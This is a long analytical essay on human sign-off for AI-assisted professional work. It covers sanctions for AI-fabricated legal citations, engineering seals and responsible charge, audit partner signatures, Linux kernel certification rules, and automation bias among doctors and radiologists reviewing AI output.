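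A database search won't catch a real case cited for something it never held, like *Liquid Dynamics* in the Overstock dispute. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may miss the error too, because the case often comes from a related area of law. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems could find errors planted in excerpts from old appeal briefs. GPT-5, equipped with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, and it raised many false alarms.

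*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows that a corrected brief can still misstate the law. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

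If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count could fall without signers reading more of the cases they cite. They might even read less, since a lawyer who confirms that the cited cases exist may not open any of them. Charlotin's database includes misdescribed cases, but only those that a court has noticed.

### Fifty rulings on lawyers

In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) examined whether Rule 11 deters lawyers. He collected 50 federal rulings from June 2023 to November 2025, leaving out self-represented people, pending cases and cases in which the judge only gave a warning. The sample includes one ruling from 2023, six from 2024 and 43 from the first eleven months of 2025. Judges declined to impose Rule 11 sanctions in only seven of the 50 cases, and in two of those they used other powers.

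The fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees were less common but often much larger. The largest was $85,567.75, against a lawyer who had filed AI-invented material in four related lawsuits.

Courts have treated similar conduct differently. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three invented cases for a motion in New York. The lawyer assumed that another attorney had found them and didn't check. The judge called this at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction, because the Second Circuit requires bad faith when a judge initiates sanctions. A federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer who had also cited three invented cases. A judge in Oregon imposed no sanction because the lawyers had themselves taken satisfactory remedial steps.

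Penalties are also uneven on appeal. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit decision in which the majority responded to a lawyer's false citations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", although a judge objected and wanted sanctions.

Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. He relies on the theory that deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift a punishment is. Several judges agree. One in Indiana wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent" after a lawyer filed briefs with invented citations three times.

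A rising count of bad filings doesn't prove that fines fail to deter carelessness. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and fines halved the share who were careless, there would still be five times as many bad filings. Rodriguez doesn't compare courts that imposed sanctions with courts that didn't, and his sample ends shortly before the count began to fall. His evidence does show that fines of a few thousand dollars didn't stop bad filings from increasing as AI use spread.

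Charlotin is less alarmed. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Both views can be right, because failures can be rare among all filings and still increase despite the fines. But his database is limited evidence of how rare they are, since it includes only the failures that courts discovered and wrote about.

Some penalties have been much heavier than the fines in Rodriguez's sample. In December 2025, an Illinois court imposed penalties of $59,500 in a case involving the Chicago Housing Authority, and said the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to discover and disclose their errors. An Oregon court imposed penalties of $15,500 and permanently dismissed the claims. A California appeals court ordered a self-represented person to pay a fine and costs totaling $64,235.

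In 2026, judges also removed lawyers. In Mississippi, Aycock barred two from her district for two years. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who lost permission to act in a Massachusetts insurance case and had to pay up to $10,000 in costs after errors in three filings.

These penalties may have contributed to the fall in 2026, since the timing fits. But a severe penalty does little to deter lawyers if punishment is unlikely. A lawyer who saves several hours of research and sees a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine faces an expected fine of only $50, although the embarrassment of being named in a published ruling may worry the lawyer more.

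### Failures after a warning

Several people failed to check their filings even after being caught, when they had the strongest reason to do so. In a New York mortgage case, a lawyer's opening brief on appeal cited six nonexistent cases, and opposing counsel noticed. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer's side then blamed citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. The reply brief admitted "a serious error" but added still more. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

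Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, also filed a corrected brief containing new invented cases. After a court ordered the government to address fabricated quotations in another filing, a federal prosecutor said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's ethics office found he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

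Many people who repeated AI errors in court filings had not yet been fined when they did so. They had only received a complaint from an opponent. Their repeat failures are therefore weaker evidence about whether fines work than about how people correct AI errors. To replace a fake case properly, a lawyer has to research the point again, and may find that no real case supports it. A lawyer short of time may instead ask the same tool for another case, or delete the quotation marks around a fake quotation.

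Some judges have responded by ordering lawyers to do the checking they skipped. In a Utah case in December 2025, the court told counsel to read the authorities they had cited and file a certificate within 30 days. Such an order does more than a fine to ensure that lawyers check their citations, though the court still has to take their word that they did.

### Duties to disclose AI use

Since December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada has required parties who include AI-generated content in a document prepared for a case to declare it in the first paragraph.

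The declaration helps only if people make it, and judging whether they do requires an estimate of how many documents AI helped to write. If the Canadian court's filers used AI as much as those in Santa Clara, roughly a third of filings might need a declaration. If only a few in every thousand had one, most filers who used AI would be ignoring the rule or would believe that it didn't cover them.

Courts can't easily detect undeclared AI use. In the Stanford study, an AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors against filings from Charlotin's database and could then estimate AI use across a whole court, but such estimates are less reliable as evidence against the author of a single document. A judge will usually discover undeclared AI use because of a mistake that would have been a violation anyway.

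The incentives also work against the rule, much as they do in copyright registration. Because a declaration invites closer scrutiny, lawyers who have checked none of their citations have more reason to keep quiet than those who have checked them all.

Other people may not realise they have anything to declare. In 2026 Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor in England, cited a non-existent case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian as saying it understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone who thinks of this as a web search would probably not declare it as AI use, but would find the mistake if they tried to read the case.

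The Guardian counted Dhillon's error among dozens of AI-related errors in court proceedings that year. Most came from people without legal qualifications who represented themselves, often in employment tribunals. The High Court had threatened contempt proceedings in *Ayinde* the year before, a more severe threat than any American fine, but a senior prosecutor still cited a case that she evidently hadn't read.

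### Who finds the errors

The judge raised sanctions in all 50 of Rodriguez's cases, though in one the opponent also asked for them. Opponents often found the errors first, as Avianca's and Overstock's lawyers did. Either way, someone other than the signer checked the filing after it was signed. Judge Mills of the Northern District of Mississippi complained that one side can create a fake brief "at the click of a button", while the other side and the court must work out which parts are true.

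This outside check sometimes nearly fails. Michael Wilner, who was handling a discovery dispute in a California insurance case, admitted that the invented authorities in a brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he found out they were fake only because he wanted to read more. The check did fail at first in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, where the trial court issued an order prepared by the husband's lawyer that relied on non-existent cases. The appeals court caught the problem and fined the lawyer $2,500. The husband's appeal brief had contained eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant.

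Court records can't show how often having to sign a filing makes a lawyer check it. When a lawyer finds that a case doesn't exist and deletes it before filing, nobody else hears about it. Thousands of lawyers may do this every week because they have to sign. But in the failures that courts do see, the signature led to no effective check and mainly settled whom to blame. A Texas judge told a lawyer who had blamed bad AI for his false quotations, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes*, 2025).

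The Delaware judge assigned the blame just as narrowly. She ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally and excused his firm because of its safeguards. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then signed without verifying the cases himself. Because he already helped run AI training, the judge didn't order him to take more.

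## Engineers, architects and accountants: seals, certificates and named partners

US engineering rules require the engineer who seals a set of plans to have directed the design while it was under way. Even a careful review of the finished drawings isn't enough, whereas a lawyer may sign a brief that someone else wrote after checking it properly. The engineer's seal is therefore one of the stricter certification requirements, and it is hard to apply when an AI system can deliver a complete design in minutes.

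### What an engineer certifies with a seal

Each US state licenses its own engineers, but the state boards share a template, the *Model Law* (2023), published by their national association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). Under the template, an engineer gets a licence through education, experience and examinations, and may then obtain a seal, which is a stamp or digital image showing their name, licence number and state.

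NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) require engineers to seal, sign and date all final drawings, specifications, reports and calculations that go to a client or a public agency. Preliminary drawings need no seal if they are marked in large bold letters as not for construction. If several engineers worked on a set of plans, each seals the sheets they were responsible for.

The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it. To claim responsible charge, which means direct control and personal supervision, an engineer must meet and document four conditions:

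1. The client brought the job directly to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and had input before they were complete.
3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes to the final version, and made them.

A conscientious lawyer reviewing a colleague's brief would meet the last two. The second has no counterpart in Rule 11 because it concerns what the signer did before the document was finished.

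States adapt the template. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* require the engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final product. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they know the work. Peter LoDuca, who read the *Mata* brief for flow and grammar, would have failed this test because he could not have answered questions about the cases it cited. The engineer also bears the burden of proving responsible charge and must keep the calculations and other records that show it.

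Until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, Tripp (2024), the board's lawyer, explains that the board dropped the word "employee" so that engineers could also supervise subcontractors. Tripp doesn't mention AI, but under the old wording a critic could easily have argued that nobody can have responsible charge of software.

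### Why sealing finished plans is an offence

*Plan stamping* means that an engineer seals plans somebody else prepared outside the engineer's responsible charge. In a typical case, a builder draws the plans for a house and pays an engineer a small fee for the seal the permit office requires. The *Model Law* makes this a ground for discipline even if the engineer looked over the plans and the house is sound.

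A finished drawing records decisions but not the reasons for them, which helps justify a rule that seems harsh. The drawing shows the width of a foundation, but not whether the designer tested the soil or guessed. An engineer involved earlier would know. An engineer hired only to approve the plans also has little reason to reject them, since the builder can hire someone more agreeable for the next job. Supervision also produces sketches, emails and calculations that a board can request, while a stamp alone doesn't show whether the engineer read the plans carefully or only glanced at them.

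An engineer can still take over someone else's design in some circumstances, such as when the original engineer is unavailable or a standard design needs adapting to a new site. The successor must then redo all the professional work, including compiling a complete design file with the criteria, calculations and building code research. Only non-professional work, such as drafting, can be kept.

Boards usually learn of plan stamping from a complaint. Building officials may compare plans with the local code before they issue a permit, but the seal doesn't show whether the engineer prepared or supervised the work. Anyone can file a written complaint, and engineers must report violations they know about. If the board pursues the case, it holds a hearing and can reprimand, fine or suspend the engineer or revoke the licence. When setting a fine, the board can consider how much the engineer gained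 and whether the amount would deter others. Withholding information from the board during a complaint is a separate offence.

An opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes in a court brief, but most engineering drawings have no such reader. If the building stands and nobody disputes the bill, a licensing board may never learn how the engineer came to seal the drawings.

### The ethics opinion on an engineer who used AI

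The National Society of Professional Engineers, a membership body, publishes opinions on ethical problems in engineering. These opinions don't bind licensing boards, but Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, applies responsible charge to AI in more detail than most official guidance.

"Engineer A" is an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review Engineer A's drafts but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site. Engineer A gives the client's information to AI software and has it draft both. Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations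 require.

NSPE's ethics board found nothing wrong with using AI in itself. It approved of how Engineer A checked the report, but not of uploading the client's private information without permission or leaving out technical citations. It also found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the plans, so sealing them was unethical.

The board compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the output and understand it before accepting it. The board had taken a similar view of older tools. In 1990 it let engineers seal drawings made with computer-aided design, and in 1998 it objected to an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM that promised to let people design highways by pointing and clicking, "no matter your design experience".

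The opinion is less clear about how much involvement is enough. The board quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, does not count. But Engineer A's work on the report consisted mostly of gathering information, writing a few prompts and checking the result afterwards, and the board considered that to be direction and control. Perhaps it expected less involvement for prose than for plans. The board would apparently have been satisfied if Engineer A had checked the plans just as thoroughly, although NSPE's definition suggests that checking alone would not be enough.

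It is also inconsistent on disclosure. The discussion says that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure, but the conclusion says Engineer A had no obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. The client had noticed that the report read as if two people had written it.

### Supervising a design that takes ten minutes

Licensing boards have mostly said that AI is a tool and the engineer remains responsible. In a position statement adopted in 2025, NCEES tells engineers to check AI output independently, to document methods and assumptions, and not to use AI to practise outside their competence. Idaho's board sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which reported a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses.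 Idaho has not made the statement part of its law or rules. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) also leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer.

Architects are in a similar position to engineers, and Nebraska applies the same test to both. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* calls for "a continuous process of examination, evaluation, communication, and direction" while the work develops.

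North Carolina has gone further than most states. Its board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) say that an engineer who uses AI must oversee all the input data and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should also keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how they validated them.

How strict this is depends on what "reproducing" means. Suppose an AI system compares 10,000 layouts for a footbridge and recommends one. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, so on a literal reading the guidelines would rule out some of the most useful things AI can do. But an engineer could independently calculate whether the recommended bridge will carry its load. Requiring only that check seems the more sensible reading, because the public needs the bridge to be safe, whether or not it is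 the best of the 10,000.

Speed is a harder problem. The rules assume that a design takes days or weeks, during which the engineer can ask questions and change course. An AI system that produces a full set of plans from one prompt leaves almost no work in progress to supervise. Tripp reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge that Stacey Smith, a former member of North Carolina's board, wrote with human assistants in mind. The test illustrates the difficulty, and six of its questions are paraphrased here.

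| Question for the engineer | Likely answer with an AI design tool |
|---|---|
| Do you set the parameters or criteria? | Yes, if the engineer chooses the loads and materials instead of accepting defaults |
| Can you require changes? | Yes |
| Are you involved from start to finish? | Only if the engineer divides the job into stages |
| Did you spend enough time during the work to understand the details? | Doubtful, if the tool finished in minutes |
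| Do you know the assistant's abilities and methods? | Partly; tests can reveal where the tool fails, but not fully how it reaches an answer |
| Did you train the assistant? | Usually not; a software company did |

An engineer can probably have responsible charge of an AI-made design by slowing the process down. For the footbridge, they could have the system list its assumptions about loads and soil, correct them, and choose among several layouts before asking for detailed drawings. An engineer who receives a finished set from a single prompt is much closer to plan stamping. They might fix this by redoing the calculations, as a successor engineer would, but the successor rule was written for work that another licensed engineer started or for a standard design. Both approaches use up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

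The records could make violations easier to prove. If the software logged the plans as finished at 2:00 and the engineer sealed them at 2:10, the engineer will struggle to meet the burden of proof in North Carolina. The board still needs a reason to ask for the log. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and whether the oversight was adequate. She recommends that firms start with scheduling and correspondence before using AI on anything that an engineer will seal.

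### Adding a partner's name to an audit

The effect of the engineer's seal is hard to measure because states have required it for so long. Auditing offers better evidence, because several countries began requiring a person's name on audits that firms were already doing.

An audit report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's accounts. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's signature, so shareholders might not know which partner had led the audit. In 2005, *Shareholder involvement*, a paper from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, proposed naming the partner in response to shareholders' concerns. The Companies Act 2006 went further and required the lead partner to sign in their own name on behalf of the firm, for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. Under the Act, being named does not add to the partner's civil liability, so any effect had to come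 mainly from reputation or a stronger sense of responsibility.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and then compared them with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe. They had no direct way to observe how carefully partners worked, so they used signs of it in the accounts:

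- Abnormal accruals fell. These are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, and they can mean that managers are manipulating profits.
- Fewer companies reported profits that met an earnings threshold, another possible sign of manipulation.
- Auditors expressed formal reservations about the accounts more often.
- Reported earnings told investors more.

Audit fees also rose significantly. In a passage reproduced in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, Carcello and Li suggest that a more accountable partner may have the audit team do more work. The higher fees fit that explanation, but partners may also have charged more because their own reputations were at stake.

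The timing is a weakness because the first signed reports covered the period of the financial crisis, when any auditor had reason to be cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones helps only if the crisis affected both groups in similar ways.

Dutch evidence differs. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied the same kind of rule in the Netherlands, using Britain before its own rule change as the comparison. They detected no substantial change in audit quality on several measures, and their tests suggested they would have noticed an economically significant one.

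The United States chose disclosure without a personal signature. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, firms must name the lead partner on Form AP, filed with the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) compared changes in audit quality and fees at affected companies with those in several comparison groups. They found no convincing evidence that the rule immediately affected quality or fees. Chan Li worked on both the British and the American studies, so the different results don't simply reflect rival groups of researchers.

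Signing might affect a partner more than disclosure does. A partner who signs has to act personally when the firm gives its opinion, while somebody else can fill in a disclosure form after the audit. Investors will see a signature at the foot of the report, but have to look up a name disclosed on a form in a regulator's database. American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits, so the form may have added little pressure. But Dutch partners signed, and their audits didn't measurably improve. The British result is encouraging but doesn't show that a personal signature reliably leads to better work.

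These studies followed working professionals, unlike laboratory experiments on signing and honesty, but they apply to AI only in part. An audit partner already had the expertise to judge the work and a team that could do more of it. If the British audits did improve, they also cost more, and a company that adopts AI to save hours may not want to pay for extra checking. The studies also measured the effect of adding a name when a partner was already in charge. A finding of no effect therefore doesn't mean that a firm could safely remove the partner or that a state could stop requiring engineers to supervise designs.

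### Deloitte's refund for a report with invented references

Much professional work needs no licensed signer. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book supposedly by a colleague of his on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

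Deloitte confirmed some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In a corrected version published in October, the firm disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

The client knew from Deloitte's name whom to hold responsible, but the name didn't ensure that anybody looked up the references, just as the signatures on the failed court filings hadn't. A named partner might have checked more carefully, though Sandeep Seth's four co-signers in the Overstock case signed his briefs without checking the citations. Deloitte had more at stake than most of those lawyers, since governments hire it for its reputation for careful work.

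### The human sign-off in the Linux kernel

Software developers don't need a licence, but some projects require a named person to sign off on each change. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, accepts code from thousands of contributors. Each change must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. The project introduced the line in 2004, while a company called SCO was suing over code it said Linux had copied.

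By adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a Linux kernel patch, a contributor agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin. They certify that they wrote the code, or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence, and that they accept a permanent public record of the contribution. They don't certify that the code works, and people who have carried out a technical review use a separate line, "Reviewed-by".

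The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the text. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. The guidance also asks contributors to name the AI tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by".

A rule about who owns the code thus now also requires contributors to read it. The original certificate may now be the harder part to sign honestly, since a contributor can review every line for bugs and still not know whether the model reproduced someone else's code. On quality, the kernel has an advantage over engineering boards because a maintainer must accept each change before it goes in. Maintainers can reject code that its author plainly doesn't understand, but their time is limited and AI lets contributors send them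 far more code. They can use the "Assisted-by" line to decide which changes to check more closely. An honest contributor also loses less by disclosing AI use than a copyright applicant does, since the applicant may get a narrower registration as a result.

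## Doctors: signing AI-drafted notes, readings and treatment decisions

Doctors sign far more often than engineers do and usually have less time for each signature. A breast-screening radiologist may read hundreds of sets of images in a week, nearly all of them normal. Like a lawyer who signs a court filing, a doctor who signs vouches for the result no matter who or what produced the first version. AI systems now help with several kinds of medical decision, and some of their mistakes are much easier for a doctor to catch than others.

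| What the doctor approves | What the rules require | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| A message or note that AI drafted | US hospitals that take Medicare patients must have the responsible clinician authenticate each entry in the record; messages to patients have no general signature rule | A finished text; the facts needed to check it are in the patient's record or the doctor's memory |
| A reading of an image that AI marked | The same hospitals must have the radiologist sign the report; European guidelines recommend two readers for breast screening | The image itself, with the AI's score or marks |
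| A decision to treat | A licensed clinician must make it, apart from a few experiments with AI prescribing | The patient's history and the AI's suggested diagnosis |
| A refusal to pay for treatment | In California, a licensed clinician must make it | The patient's file and the software's recommendation |

### Messages and notes

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient questions and could edit each one before sending it. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed the warning signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

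At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only five of the 20 noticed the problem with the child's reply, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each error, at least another fifth edited the draft but left the mistake in place, much as Michael Doell made typographical changes to the Overstock brief without looking up its cases. A log showing that a doctor edited a message is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked it.

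The patients were fictitious, and these figures don't show how many doctors would have made the same mistakes when writing the replies themselves. In a real clinic, a doctor who knew the child might worry sooner, but would also have other patients waiting. Still, the doctors' only task was to review messages, and they were trained to recognise ketoacidosis.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study of real messages. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones, and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system. If correcting a bad draft takes longer than writing a fresh reply, careful doctors will save the least time with AI, and a clinic that expects it to speed everyone up will put pressure on those doctors.

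California passed a law in 2024 that requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. This exemption makes sense if the clinician reads carefully. If the clinician only skims the draft, the patient loses the warning and gets little benefit from the review.

Doctors may be better at checking notes of their own consultations, because they were in the room. "Ambient" AI tools listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, included 141 who used such tools. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. While 41% corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant.

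These are the doctors' own accounts, so they leave out any errors the doctors overlooked. The doctors also said the tools made more mistakes when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history. A doctor's memory of the conversation is probably also least reliable in those cases.

Some evidence suggests that doctors don't simply adopt what an AI system gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, compared clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the assessments.

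### Radiologists who follow a wrong suggestion

A radiologist can check an AI system's suggestion against the image on the screen, without opening a record or remembering a conversation. Even so, wrong suggestions can have a large effect on the radiologist's reading. The best-known experiment on this is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it along with later work.

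Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

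Those figures almost certainly overstate the problem in real clinics. As Sánchez notes, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a real product would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers. But the experiment shows that experts can look at the evidence and still adopt a wrong answer.

Later studies have been small. In one of them, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI, while very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. Experience may therefore protect readers better in some tasks than in others.

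In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases chosen to include many AI errors. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's help. Seeing no mark from the AI evidently reassured them. A missed cancer is also more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to further tests that should correct it, while a woman whose scan looks clear is sent home without them.

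The same problem may arise when the advice comes from a colleague instead of an AI. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, it reduced their accuracy about equally. Peter LoDuca similarly trusted his colleague's research.

### How a Swedish trial decided who needed two readers

Despite these experiments, radiologists working with AI have found more cancers than radiologists working without it. The strongest evidence comes from a trial in southwest Sweden that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main measure, the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before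 the next round.

Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of the cancers found either at screening or between screenings, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the researchers' preset standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

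The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 but did not decide who had cancer. The scores were calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each one. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows that cancers were spread unevenly across the AI-supported group.

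| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second radiologist reading the low-scoring scans would have spent months looking at scans of healthy women. Skipping those second readings cut the total number of readings by 44.3%, and a second radiologist still read the scans from the group in which one woman in 14 had a detectable cancer. Requiring a second signature on every scan is an inefficient way to find cancer if nearly all the cancers are in a small group that software can identify.

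The researchers also planned for automation bias. They told the radiologists each woman's risk score to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", since someone who knows that a scan is high-risk will look at it more suspiciously. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the unmarked images first, so they formed their own opinion before seeing the marks.

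The radiologists used their own judgement. The researchers had told them to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% for more tests, except for obvious false alarms. The AI put 490 examinations in this category, but the radiologists recalled only 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer. Radiologists who approved the AI's output by default would have recalled nearly all 490.

The trial has limits. All the reading took place at one centre with one AI product, and most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The AI-supported group also had more *in situ* cancers, early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these might never have harmed the patient. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detection saves lives. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

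Doctors could also lose some of their skill. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI into colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In procedures done without the AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients might explain the drop.

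*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on how often radiologists disagree with AI. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany, where 119 radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

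The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it provided a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had already read the images and seen nothing wrong. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the rest, so they weren't accepting alerts automatically, though some of the rejections may have been mistakes.

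Radiologists gained much less from overruling the software in the other direction. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women examined, and 20 had cancer, which is about 94 false alarms for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared all the examinations it tagged as normal without a human reader, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, with 15% fewer recalls.

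That is a serious argument against requiring a person to read every scan, though it would be little comfort to the 20 women. The calculation also assumes that the software keeps performing as well as it did in the study. If it began to miss a certain kind of tumour after an update, human readers might notice within weeks. Without them, the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

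### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

If a reading was wrong, the radiologist who signed it is the natural target of a lawsuit. Under US malpractice law, liability depends on whether the doctor departed from the customary standard of care, and AI is too new in most fields for a custom to exist. Sánchez points out that a doctor can be blamed either for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. Cases involving AI are only starting to arrive. In September 2026, a BMJ opinion article reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

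With few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some versions did not mention AI, and the others gave varying information about it. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, warned that radiologists could be worse off than if they had missed the same thing without AI.

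Mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the two had disagreed, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors also blamed radiologists less when told how often the AI made mistakes.

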